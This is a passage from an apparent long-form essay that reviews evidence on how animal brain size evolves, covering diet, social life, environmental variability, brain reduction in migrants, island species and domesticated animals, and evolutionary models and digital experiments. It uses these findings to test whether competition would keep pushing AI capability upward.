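Grabowski and colleagues used a method that allows for delays in brain evolution, since a species that changed its diet recently may still have a brain suited to the old one. In 128 primate species, both diet and social life helped explain brain size. Together, diet, mating system and group size explained 31% of the variation left after accounting for body size. Species with more complex mating systems tended to have larger brains, although larger group size itself was associated with slightly smaller brains. Grabowski and colleagues also offer a different explanation for why fruit-eaters have relatively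 larger brains than leaf-eaters. Fruit was probably the ancestral diet of monkeys and apes, so leaf-eaters' brains may have become relatively smaller as their guts grew, rather than fruit-eaters' brains becoming larger.

More recent work on primates also finds both ecological and social effects. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) reports that species that travel farther each day, presumably to find food, have larger brains, and that population density, a stand-in for social complexity, has a weaker effect on the brain as a whole. The social explanation has less support outside the primates. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) reports that home range size seems to be the best predictor of brain size in carnivores. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared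 1,886 bird species and found strong effects of how chicks develop and how adults forage. Social bonds and territorial behaviour also had effects, but in the opposite direction to what the social brain hypothesis predicts.

Even a firm link between brain size and group size would not show that competition made brains larger. Larger groups offer more chances to cooperate as well as to compete, and animals that evolved big brains for some other reason may be able to live in larger groups.

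### Big brains in changeable places

A third explanation does not depend on rivals. The cognitive buffer hypothesis, which Daniel Sol has done much to develop, holds that a large brain protects an animal against change, because a flexible animal can find new food when the old food fails. The idea resembles Levins's argument for generalists, except that the protection comes from flexible behaviour instead of a broad diet.

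*Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) combined brain sizes for over 1,200 species with satellite data on how much plant growth varies over time. Birds from more variable places had larger brains relative to their body size. The reconstructed history is consistent with brains growing when birds moved into more seasonal regions, but the birds that moved there could also have had large brains already. In 2017, Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero found support for this second explanation. Populations of larger-brained birds were more stable when conditions changed, but the large brains had often evolved before the birds colonised variable habitats. Variable habitats may therefore affect which lineages can live there without having made any of them more intelligent.

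Harsh, unpredictable winters can favour small brains as well as large ones. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (Fristoe and Botero, 2019) examined 2,062 species and found two different kinds of bird in the places where winters are harshest and least predictable. Some have large brains and cope by planning, innovating and changing their behaviour. Others have small brains and large bodies, and eat coarse food that is hard to digest but easy to find. They endure bad seasons or recover quickly afterwards. Birds of intermediate brain size are relatively scarce there.

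This is one of the most useful results for the question of AI competition because the same conditions support both solutions, and neither has displaced the other. If the ratchet claim held for these birds, the small-brained species should be losing ground wherever flexible ones can live. Instead, toughness is a lasting alternative to intelligence and requires less energy.

The large brains of island birds are also hard to explain by competition. In 2018 Ferran Sayol and colleagues compared more than 1,900 bird species and found that island birds had larger brains for their body size than their mainland relatives, mostly because they had evolved larger brains after reaching the islands. Islands usually have fewer competing species than the mainland, so competition between species is an unlikely cause. Competition within a species could still be severe, and a bird on a small island also has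 to cope with worsening conditions because it can't fly off to a better region.

### Simulating the human brain

The growth of the human brain happened only once, so comparisons between species can't establish what caused it. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) therefore uses a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms from the challenges people faced. Researchers can add or remove rivalry in the model and see what evolves, which makes it the most direct biological test of whether rivalry drives the evolution of cognition that uses a lot of energy.

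The model follows a population of females. Each has three kinds of tissue: brain, reproductive tissue, and everything else. Tissue takes energy to grow and maintain, and energy that goes into one kind is unavailable for the others. Some of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, so an adult's skill ends up proportional to the size of her brain. She uses her skills to get food, and her energy budget depends on her success at this and on her body mass:

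*energy budget = K × success × (body mass)^β*

Here *K* and *β* are constants estimated from data. Her success depends on her competence, *c*, which rises with skill, and on the difficulty of the challenge, *d*. Leaving aside the food her mother provides while she is young,

*success = c/(c + d)*

A female faces four kinds of challenge. In an ecological challenge, she works alone against nature, as when digging up roots. In a cooperative challenge, she and a partner of the same age combine their skills against nature. In the other two, she competes for food against another female, or she and a partner compete against another pair. The most important difference is in the difficulty, *d*, which is fixed for challenges against nature but equals the rival's competence in a competition.

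Suppose everyone begins with a competence of 1, and nature's difficulty is also 1. A female who doubles her competence to 2 raises her success at digging roots from 50% to 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, and her descendants keep that gain even when everyone else has it too. If she competes against rivals instead, the first female to reach 2 also succeeds 67% of the time. But as her descendants spread, her descendants' rivals also have a competence of 2, and success falls back to 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, so they all have larger brains to feed but no more food than before.

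The last step is to let growth evolve. A female's genes determine how much energy she puts into each tissue at each age, and the program searches for a pattern of growth that no rare mutant can beat. González-Forero and Gardner repeated this for every mix of the four challenges, keeping the energy requirements of brain and body fixed, and looked for the mix that produced sizes closest to a modern woman's brain of about 1.3 kg and body of about 50 kg. The best fit was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups, and no competition between individuals.

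These percentages are each type of challenge's share of the challenges a female faces, not how much each type contributes to her brain size. In the model, ecological challenges enlarge the brain, while cooperation shrinks it because a female who can rely on her partner's skill needs less of her own. Ecological challenges alone produce brains and bodies about the size of Neanderthals', which were larger than those of modern humans. Adding the other challenges reduces both to modern human size.

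Rivalry between individuals led to larger brains when the returns to skill diminished slowly, though bodies stayed far too small to be human, and to smaller brains when the returns diminished quickly. With more rivalry, food could become so hard to win that females reproduced early instead of growing their brains and bodies. Competition between groups, combined with a good deal of cooperation, could start the arms race that the social explanation predicts, but brain size then rose and fell in cycles or collapsed.

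Even where rivalry between individuals made brains smaller, it raised brain size relative to body size, because bodies shrank more. A researcher comparing species by relative brain size could count this as evidence that competition makes animals clever.

The model's second condition for human-sized brains is that the returns to skill diminish slowly, so that a young person who already knows a lot still gains from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, because a child can go on learning from skills that others have built up. Their model doesn't include culture, so this is a guess about why returns would diminish slowly. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models culture explicitly and makes it the main force behind larger brains.

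### How far to trust the model

In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) praised the method for making exact predictions that can be proved wrong, but noted that some results are sensitive to details, such as how skill translates into reproductive success. McElreath added that a model of humans alone has no clear significance for other species.

González-Forero and Gardner chose values for several of the model's 26 parameters, all concerning skill and learning, because they gave realistic growth when females faced only ecological challenges. They then kept these values while testing the social explanations, which may have tilted the result toward ecology. They could also adjust three shares to match two numbers, adult brain and body size, so a close match is not very surprising.

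Rivalry in the model is also narrow. Females compete only for food and only with others of their own age. Everyone has the same chance of dying each year, so using cunning to win a mate or escape an enemy has no effect. The model leaves out males, though much of the Machiavellian argument concerns males competing for rank and mates.

The finding that rivalry alone doesn't sustain a large brain is still more convincing than the exact percentages, because it follows from the structure of a contest. If success depends only on being better than a rival, and the rival improves equally, neither gains any extra energy to support the improvement. The finding also doesn't depend on treating social skill as useless elsewhere, since females in the model use the same skills for all four kinds of challenge. A contest can still push a population to put more energy into brains for a time, much as the two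 companies in the earlier example spent more to win a single prize, but the food to support this has to come from something other than the contest.

### A by-product of fertility

The 2018 model predicted the endpoint of evolution but not the path to it. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models the path. The simulation starts with ancestors on the scale of australopiths, early relatives of humans with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. When they then face more ecological challenges and more slowly diminishing returns to learning, their brains evolve from about 0.6 kg to about 1.3 kg. By varying the challenges and the returns to learning, the model comes close to the adult brain and body sizes of seven species in the human family, though the match also depends partly on how partners' skills combine.

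The revised model also gives an unexpected account of what selection was acting on. Fertility in it depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and no trait affects survival. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. Brain size changes only because it is genetically correlated with them:

*change in brain size ∝ Σ (covariance of brain size with follicles at age j) × (selection on follicles at age j)*

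The sum runs over all ages. A mutation that puts more energy into the brain during childhood may leave its carriers with fewer follicles at 12 but more at 30. If the later gain outweighs the earlier loss, the mutation spreads and larger brains evolve. If the covariance were zero at every age, brain size would not evolve. Hard ecological challenges and slowly diminishing returns to learning matter because they create the positive covariance in later life.

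González-Forero concludes that the large human brain could be a by-product of selection for fertility, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, acknowledge that the model's assumptions about fertility and survival rule out direct selection on the brain. The brain still affects fitness indirectly, because its skills bring in the energy for the rest of the body. When these indirect effects are included, larger brains raise fitness early in the simulation and slightly lower it by the end.

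More important for the ratchet claim, the outcome depends on the starting point. Under the same conditions that produce modern human brains, ancestors with small bodies can lose most of their brain, because their brain size and later fertility become negatively correlated.

The simulated history doesn't always match the fossils. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles found that, on a rough conversion to calendar time, simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size within about 1.1 million years, much sooner than the fossils indicate. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, reaches the right size only after swinging between 400 g and almost 1,000 g. In the model, early humans also get most of their food by cooperating and later ones get most of it alone, which is hard to reconcile with chimpanzee behavior. These problems make the model a poor guide to dates and are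 a reason to compare it with other models before accepting its account of causes.

### Conditions the cases share

Every lineage with a large brain had a dependable source of energy, but the source varied. Fasting humans feed their brains partly with ketone bodies, which the liver makes from fat, and some researchers thought this ability was essential to the growth of the human brain. Jebb and Hiller (2018), in *Recurrent loss of HMGCS2 shows that ketogenesis is not essential*, found that the ancestors of dolphins and elephants lost the gene for making ketone bodies before their brains expanded. Dolphins' brains still reached 3.7 times the size expected for a mammal of their weight. An early relative of elephants had a brain a fifth of the expected size, while modern elephants' brains are about twice that expected. Dolphins can keep their blood sugar high through a three-day fast, probably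 by making sugar from protein.

In birds and mammals, parents supply much of this energy before the brain's benefits can make up for it. Investors similarly pay to train an AI company's model before the model has earned anything. The animal must then live long enough to use what it has learned. Larger-brained species generally grow up later and have fewer young, and in most mammals and birds they also live longer.

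Greater skill must also keep bringing in more resources. It can do this when animals eat fruit, forage over wide ranges or face variable seasons, or when a culture contains more knowledge than one person can learn. Rivals can make skill more valuable, but they also offset its benefits as they improve.

Finally, van Schaik and colleagues expect large brains to evolve more easily when the skills they provide are general. A brain has to help an animal find energy for itself and its young, and improve survival or reproduction enough to justify the energy the brain uses. A skill that works in only one setting is unlikely to do all of this, whereas one that helps with feeding, parenting and avoiding predators can. This reason for favouring general skills has little to do with beating competitors.

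## Animals that lost costly brains, and the long-run trend

The ratchet claim's fourth premise is that a population keeps the capability it has gained. Large brains are a good test of this because a lineage that evolves one can later evolve a smaller one. Biologists have found such reductions in birds, bats, primates, island mammals and livestock, and in most of these cases the animals kept competing for food and mates.

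### Smaller brains in migrants

Birds that live where winters are hard can stay and cope, or fly somewhere warmer. Sol, Garcia and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Divergence in Brain Size between Migratory and Resident Birds*, compared 600 species of passerines, the order that includes sparrows, warblers and crows. The farther a species migrates, the smaller its brain tends to be for its body size. Across the whole order, migration distance accounts for only about 7% of the variation in brain size that body size doesn't explain. In three families, including the Old World warblers, the difference between migrants and residents accounts for 17% to 57% of that variation. In the crow family, there is no clear difference between migrants and residents.

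The reconstructed history of passerine birds suggests that migration came before smaller brains. The earliest passerines probably had large brains and stayed in one region all year. Some of their descendants moved into seasonal regions and began to migrate, and their brains then shrank. Once a lineage was migratory, its brain was more likely to shrink than to grow. This order is evidence against the idea that small brains forced some birds to migrate because less flexible birds would struggle to survive the winter at home.

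To look for the cause, Sol and colleagues used path analysis, which divides the correlation between two traits into a direct link and links that run through other traits. Suppose the correlation between migration and brain size is −0.25, migration shortens incubation with a coefficient of −0.4, and longer incubation enlarges the brain with a coefficient of 0.2. The link through incubation is then −0.4 × 0.2, or −0.08, which leaves −0.17, or 68% of the total, for the direct link. In the real data, the direct link also made up just over 68%, and the rest involved metabolic rate, incubation time and body mass.

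Sol and colleagues suggest that learning is less useful to migrants because what a bird learns at one stopover is soon out of date, and a habit that is safe in one place may be fatal where the predators are different. Migratory passerines seem to explore less and to invent fewer new ways of feeding. The explanation also fits Stephens's condition for learning, that experience must remain a good guide for long enough to be used. But the direct link in a path analysis is only the part of the relationship that the measured traits don't explain. Energy could still be the reason, because a bird can support a brain by shrinking another organ, which its overall metabolic rate wouldn't reveal.

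Evidence from bats makes the energy explanation more likely. McGuire and Ratcliffe (2010), in *Light enough to travel*, found that migratory bats also have smaller brains than sedentary ones, though the difference is subtler than in birds. Sedentary birds may need large brains to switch foods in winter. Bats have less flexible diets, so this can't be the main reason for the difference in bats, and McGuire and Ratcliffe attribute it to the brain's weight and energy use. Safi, Seid and Dechmann (2005), in *Bigger is not always better*, had reached a similar conclusion from the body mass, wing area and brain size of 104 bat species. They described brain size as a compromise between cognitive needs and the energy required for flight. They also argued that brains had shrunk in several bat lineages and grown in others, as Yao, Brown and colleagues (2012) recall in *Evolutionary change in the brain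 size of bats*.

### Parasites and the sea squirt

Some parasites have lost far more. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites of fish and worms, descend from relatives of jellyfish and have no nerve cells. They still have to compete for hosts and survive the hosts' immune systems, but the host finds food and avoids predators for them.

Animals that settle in one place can also manage with less of a brain. Oysters and mussels have no head and only a few small clusters of nerve cells, although they belong to the same phylum as octopuses and probably descend from ancestors that had heads. The sea squirt is the usual example, but it doesn't fit as well. After its swimming larva attaches itself to a rock, it breaks down most of its nervous system but also builds a new one, and the adult's small brain has more nerve cells than the larva had. The popular story that it eats its own brain because it no longer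 needs one is therefore misleading. The change also takes place within one animal's life, so it isn't an evolutionary loss.

### Islands with and without rivals

*Myotragus balearicus* was a goat-like animal, about 50 cm tall at the shoulder, that lived on Mallorca and Menorca. *Body Shape and Life Style of the Extinct Balearic Dormouse Hypnomys* reports that its lineage evolved there for more than five million years without mammalian carnivores or competing herbivores, and that its extinction was probably related to the arrival of humans.

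Estimates of how much brain it lost have come down. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, a paper on the energy that insect eyes use, repeats an older estimate of a 50% loss relative to similar animals of the same weight. Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei*, estimate a loss of about 17% relative to bovids (the family of cattle, sheep and goats) that lived at about the time its ancestors reached the islands. Some of that smaller difference may have existed before the lineage left the mainland. The estimate depends heavily on which mainland animal one takes as the ancestor.

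Orgebin and colleagues scanned the skulls of another island ruminant, the five-horned *Hoplitomeryx*, which lived on what is now the Gargano peninsula in Italy. Its brain was 68% of the size expected for its weight, compared with 44% for *Myotragus*. They suggest that competitors and predators may explain the difference. *Hoplitomeryx* competed with several closely related species, and a giant eagle, a giant barn owl and crocodiles may have hunted it. *Myotragus* had no such competitors and few predators. On this reading, the animal that faced more competition kept more of its brain, as the ratchet claim would predict.

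However, this compares only two species, and the explanations for *Myotragus* conflict on the key point of whether competition fell or rose. Orgebin and colleagues say the animal was released from competition, predation and food shortages. According to *Fly Photoreceptors*, predation fell but competition for limited food *increased*, presumably among members of the same species. If food was the main problem, competition helped shrink the brain.

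Island life doesn't always have this effect. The island birds described earlier evolved larger brains, and *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* reports the same for a miniature fox from islands off California.

*Homo floresiensis*, a human relative, may have evolved a smaller brain on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its brain weighed about 380 g, less than a third the size of ours. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* (Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues, 2010) found that this loss was within the range of other primates if the species weighed no more than about 24 kg and descended from one of the smaller-brained early humans. The paper also cites a subspecies of orangutan on Borneo that has a smaller brain than other orangutans, perhaps because its food is often scarce.

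### Pigs and dogs

Farm animals and pets are the closest animal equivalent to AI systems under breeder selection, because people decide which animals reproduce. The usual explanation for their smaller brains is that people feed them, protect them and find them mates, so their brains have less to do.

Pigs were thought to have lost the most, with brains 30% to 40% smaller than those of wild boar. Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues examined 92 adult skulls for *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* (2024) and found a difference of only about 18% between wild boar and mainland farm pigs, which was not statistically significant. Wild boar that the researchers caught at six months and raised in captivity had brains as large as those of hunted boar, or slightly larger, so an easy life does not by itself make the brain grow less. If pigs' brains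 did shrink, the cause was probably generations of breeding.

For their body size, dogs have brains more than 24% smaller than wolves do. Garamszegi and Kolm (2024), in *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, tested whether this is unusual within the dog family. They used the relationship between brain and body size in other canids to predict the brain size of a dog, then compared the prediction with 11 ancient breeds. Eight breeds fell within the predicted range, and only the akita, the Alaskan malamute and the chow chow had brains clearly smaller than expected. Comparing dogs only with wolves therefore exaggerates how much domestication shrinks brains.

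The raccoon dog, a wild animal, is the real exception in the canid family. More than 99% of the predictions for its brain size were too high. It is the only canid that hibernates, and a hibernating animal's brain needs energy through months without food. We can't establish from one species that this is why its brain is small, but Garamszegi and Kolm point out that hibernating mammals generally seem to have smaller brains.

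An animal with a smaller brain isn't necessarily less able in its niche. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues note in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (2023) that dogs and domestic rats have better social, learning and memory skills than their wild counterparts. Like Intercom's Apex, a domestic animal may be well suited to the people it depends on while lacking abilities it no longer needs.

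### Whether a lost brain comes back

Dollo's law, a rule of thumb in biology, holds that a lineage never regains a trait it has lost. Escaped farm animals are a natural test, since they again face predators and uncertain food. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such animals, reports that many studies have found no regrowth of the brain. The animals may lack the necessary genetic variation, or may not have had enough time. Dingoes, however, have lived wild in Australia for at least 3,000 years and have larger brains than domestic dogs of similar size.

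American mink look like a faster exception. Fur farmers have bred them since the 1920s, and escaped mink have bred in the wild in Poland for more than 40 generations. Pohle and colleagues measured 292 skulls and found that, relative to skull length, farm mink had smaller braincases than wild North American mink, by 23% in males and 29% in females. The braincases of feral mink were within 7% to 8% of the wild size.

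But most of this recovery took place in the body. Farmers bred mink for size, and a farm male's skull is about 15% longer than a wild male's. If the skull had kept its shape, the braincase would have about 50% more volume. It has only 14% more, so it is small relative to the skull, even though farm mink had lost no brain volume in absolute terms. In feral males, the skull became shorter again while the braincase stayed almost exactly the same size, so the braincase became larger relative to the skull without any gain in brain volume.

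The same problem affects much of the evidence on relative brain size. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, examined more than 1,400 living and extinct species and found that changes in relative brain size often came from changes in the body. Elephants evolved relatively large brains while becoming enormous, because their brains grew even faster than their bodies. Seals with similar brain sizes vary widely in body size, probably because of the move into water. Some reductions do seem to reflect changes in the brain itself, since brains shrank more than bodies in bats, marsupials and several groups of rodents and insect-eaters.

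Feral pigs are a clearer test than mink. After about 200 years in the Australian wild, feral pigs had brains 14% smaller than those of wild boar and no larger than those of farm pigs. Cucchi and colleagues had expected the wild to favour larger brains, because the pigs needed to be more flexible there. Many of these pigs die of starvation or drought, and the team thinks scarce food favoured smaller bodies and brains. Feral pigs in Sardinia have regained larger brains, with densely packed neurons in the region that handles smell, but Pohle and colleagues note that not all of the old functions have returned.

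Some small mammals shrink and regrow their brains every year. In common shrews, the braincase shrinks before winter and grows again in spring. *Geographic patterns in seasonal changes of body mass, skull, and brain size* lists 16 mammal species with seasonal changes in the brain or braincase, most of them shrews. A shrew can regrow its brain because it still has the genes for building the larger one. A lineage whose genes have changed can regain a larger brain only through suitable new mutations or genetic variation that survives in the population.

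### Why the brains shrank

In most of these animals, either the brain became harder to supply with energy or something else took over part of its work. Flight, hibernation and poor food make each gram of brain a greater burden on the animal. A farmer, a host or a warm place to spend the winter removes problems that a larger brain would help to solve.

In the earlier model, the best level of capability is *c\* = a/k − 1*, and either change lowers it. If outside help halves the reward *a*, or scarce food doubles the cost *k*, a best level of 9 falls to 4. If both happen, it falls to 1.5, and selection favours smaller brains for as long as those conditions last.

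Brains can shrink while competition continues, because the shrinkage happens when animals with smaller brains leave more descendants. Competition for food can even speed up the loss. Some social insects, and perhaps recent humans, have also lost brain size, possibly because group members can rely on one another (discussed in a later section). For AI systems, the equivalent changes would be more expensive computing, or tools and people that do part of the work. For example, a model's own skill at arithmetic matters less if it can call a calculator.

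### Arms races and the Red Queen

These cases show that lineages can lose capabilities that take many resources to maintain, but the overall trend could still be upward. The usual argument for such a trend is that rivals force one another to improve. If foxes become better at finding rabbits, only the more alert rabbits survive, and the foxes must then improve again to catch them. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described such contests as arms races in 1979. They argued that rabbits face stronger pressure than foxes, because losing a chase kills a rabbit but only deprives a fox of a meal.

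The biologist Leigh Van Valen had proposed a broader version of the idea in 1973, after studying how long groups of species last in the fossil record. He found that within many groups, a lineage's risk of extinction was about the same at any age. If lineages became steadily better adapted, the risk should have fallen with age. He proposed that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, so each improvement in one makes life harder for the rest. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

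The Red Queen hypothesis implies constant change, but not necessarily in any particular direction. Suppose a parasite can infect a host only if it has a key that matches the host's lock. If most hosts have lock A, parasites with key A spread. Hosts with lock B then do better and become common, so parasites with key B spread, and eventually lock A is safer again. Both sides keep evolving, but neither becomes more complex or more capable.

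An arms race favours whatever defeats the rival for the least energy, so even one that begins with escalation can stop favouring intelligence. Prey can defend themselves with better judgement, but also with a shell. Garamszegi and Kolm mention evidence that animals with armour or spines tend to have smaller brains.

### Two kinds of upward trend

Brain size can trend upward even if selection doesn't favour larger brains in general. In the 1980s and 1990s, the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Daniel McShea distinguished two kinds of trend. In a driven trend, brain size is more likely to increase than to decrease in each lineage, so the whole population moves upward. In a passive trend, it is no more likely to increase than to decrease, but lineages start near a minimum and have room to spread only upward, so the maximum keeps rising. Gould argued that the growth in complexity over the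 history of life as a whole is passive. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, and bacteria are still its most common form.

A random walk illustrates the difference. Suppose 1,024 lineages start at level 0, the smallest brain an animal can live with. In each round, every lineage is equally likely to rise or fall by one level, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there instead of falling. The table gives the expected results.

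| Rounds | Lineages at level 0 | Average level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 384 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 10 | 252 | 2.08 | 10 |

The record rises to level 10 even though nothing favours larger brains, and level 0 is still the most common after ten rounds. The average also rises, because lineages can drift up from the minimum but not below it. So a rising average doesn't prove that larger brains are favoured, though it is better evidence than a rising record.

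Now suppose larger brains are usually a disadvantage, so that a lineage has only a one-in-four chance of rising in each round. The population settles with two-thirds of its lineages at level 0 and an average level of 0.5. About four of the 1,024 lineages are still at level 5 or higher at any time, and eventually one will reach level 10. The highest level reached so far keeps rising, ever more slowly, while the typical lineage stays at level 0.

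McShea proposed ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart. One is to check whether the minimum rises as well as the maximum. In a driven trend the small members of a group tend to disappear or grow, whereas in a passive trend they remain. Another is to compare descendants with their ancestors in lineages well above the minimum, which have room to move in both directions. If most of the descendants are still larger, the trend is driven.

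### Brain size in primates

In such comparisons, primates show a driven trend toward larger brains. Montgomery and colleagues reconstructed the brain and body sizes of ancestral primates from 37 living and 23 extinct species. A model with a built-in upward tendency fitted brain size better than one without it, but it did not fit body size better.

Absolute brain mass fell on only 10 of the 70 branches of the family tree and relative brain size on only 3, while body mass fell on almost half. If brain mass were as likely to fall as to rise, so few decreases would be extremely unlikely. The count partly reflects the method, because the researchers estimated ancestral brains with a model that assumes an upward tendency. But they used that model only after it fit the data better than its rival, so the trend is probably real.

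Brain mass also fell in several lemurs, in marmosets and their relatives, and in mangabeys, a group of African monkeys. In every case the body shrank as well. Montgomery and colleagues found no single ecological cause and no link with islands. Relative brain size fell on three branches of the primate tree, apparently mainly because the body grew faster than the brain, as may have happened in gorillas.

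The human branch has the largest increase in absolute brain mass, almost four times the second largest, but ranks only seventh when the increase is measured as a percentage of the ancestor's brain. Three of the four largest percentage increases came very early in primate history. The largest increases in *relative* brain size were in tarsiers and in the aye-aye, a lemur that hunts for grubs at night. Neither is more sociable than its close relatives, so rivalry within large groups is unlikely to explain these increases. The aye-aye's brain is large partly because of its sense of smell.

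### After the dinosaurs

The best fossil evidence that competition raises cognitive capability comes from mammals that lived after the dinosaurs died out. Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, used CT scans, 34 of them new, to measure the brain cavities of fossil skulls. In the first ten million years after the extinction, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains, so relative brain size fell. It then rose independently in several lineages, including early relatives of horses, dogs, whales and primates. Meat-eaters and omnivores came to have relatively larger brains than plant-eaters, though relative brain size rose in both groups.

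Bertrand and colleagues attribute this to how full ecosystems were. At first, so many niches were vacant that a larger body was enough to succeed. A large brain used a great deal of energy and "would have probably been detrimental", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022). Once ecosystems filled up, competition intensified and brains expanded. The older groups with smaller brains eventually died out.

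If this is right, general capability can stagnate while competition is weak and rise once it becomes strong, much as the ratchet claim requires. But Bertrand and colleagues infer competition from the timing, and other things changed at about the same time, including a sharp warming of the climate. The brain also grew unevenly. The neocortex and a region that helps control eye movements expanded, but the region for smell did not, so some of the increase may reflect better vision and balance more than broader ability.

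Researchers also disagree about how relative brain size changed just after the extinction. Smaers and colleagues, relying mostly on living species, inferred that it increased, but the fossils studied by Bertrand and colleagues indicate that it fell. Fossils from that period are more direct evidence, because an analysis of living species can easily miss a temporary decline.

When small-brained groups die out, average relative brain size can rise even if no lineage evolves a larger brain. Suppose ten species have a relative brain size of 1.0 and ten have 1.5, for an average of 1.25. If five of the small-brained species die out, the average rises to 1.33. In the Price equation, the whole increase comes from the selection term between species, and the transmission term is zero.

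A similar pattern appears in the much more recent extinctions that removed mammoths and many other large animals. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out. After allowing for body size and ancestry, they found that species with larger brains were more likely to survive. Researchers usually attribute the extinctions to human hunters or a changing climate, and large brains may have helped animals cope with either. This supports the second premise of the ratchet claim in times of rapid change, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary competition between species.

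### A record and an average

In the largest comparison, *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) studied 1,504 species and found that an upward trend is the exception among mammals. They also found that the logarithm of brain mass follows a curve when plotted against the logarithm of body mass, because brain mass rises more slowly with body mass in large animals than in small ones. Biologists usually fit a straight line to this plot, which makes many large species seem to have undersized brains. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, a later paper, reports the same curve in birds.

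The correction weakens some of the earlier findings. Smaers and colleagues sorted mammals into 30 groups, many with different slopes of brain size against body size, and interpreted the differences as changes in how selection acted on brains and bodies. But a single curve fits the data of Venditti and colleagues better than a separate straight line for each order does. Some apparent gains and losses of relative brain size may therefore come from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship.

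Venditti and colleagues then tested for a trend by adding up the changes in relative brain size along each species' line of descent. If most changes were increases, the species with the most total change would have the largest brains for their body size, whereas if increases and decreases were equally common, those species would include both large-brained and small-brained ones. They found an upward trend across mammals as a whole, but when they examined each order separately, they found it only in primates, carnivores and rodents. The other mammals, taken together, showed no significant trend.

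The trend was strongest in primates, where brains grew on over 80% of branches and bodies on fewer than 65%. It has lasted more than 55 million years. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. In bats, it changed at about 40% of the background rate, possibly because flight limits how much brain a bat can carry.

The upward trends in these three orders are driven in McShea's sense, but that doesn't identify the cause. Venditti and colleagues suggest that the cause in primates could be social life, diet, longer maternal care, or hand-eye coordination for grasping. Only social life has much to do with rivals. Nearly all other mammals have also competed for tens of millions of years without showing the same trend.

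The average across all mammals therefore rose because of a minority of orders. Suppose, similarly, that 100 lineages of AI systems all start at capability 2. If three of them climb to 52 and the rest never change, the highest capability rises from 2 to 52 and the average from 2 to 3.5. The median, which describes the typical lineage, stays at 2.

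## Experiments with competing programs

In experiments with competing programs, the experimenter writes the rules and can change one at a time. This can separate causes that tend to occur together in nature, where biologists have to infer from skulls and family trees what selection favored in bats or primates. However, the experiments are small and artificial, and most measure something much narrower than general capability.

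### Selection for fast copying

The best-known early experiment used molecules instead of programs. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman's group mixed RNA from a virus called Qβ with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. They let the RNA multiply, moved a sample to a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. Molecules that multiplied faster made up more of each sample, and no other trait affected their share. By the end the RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. *Protein engineering* reports that the final RNA multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor.

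Accounts differ on how far the RNA shrank, perhaps because the group produced several such molecules. *Viruses and Evolution* gives a fall from 4,217 nucleotides (the units of RNA) to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives 3,300 to 470. Either way, the RNA lost more than 85% of its length. The lost parts included instructions for the virus's protein coat, which take time to copy and are useless in a test tube.

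The RNA could also gain an ability under the same rules. When the group added a little ethidium bromide, which interferes with copying, to the tubes, the RNA picked up three mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant to the chemical.

Around 1990, Thomas Ray ran a similar contest in a computer system called Tierra, where programs copied themselves one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) write in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that Tierra selected only for fast copying, so programs grew shorter and shorter. Ray's original program had 80 instructions, and some of its descendants could still copy themselves with only 22. Others, with 45, had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Ray called them parasites. Like the parasitic relatives of jellyfish, they could be simpler because they relied on a host.

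### Rewards for simple steps

In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves and can earn extra processor time by performing calculations. A program that calculates more needs more instructions, so it takes longer to copy.

Suppose a program needs 100 steps to copy itself, and the code for a calculation adds 20. If the calculation brings no extra processor time, the longer program reproduces at 100/120, or 83%, of the shorter one's rate and dies out. If the calculation doubles the program's processor time, the longer program reproduces at 167% of the shorter one's rate and takes over.

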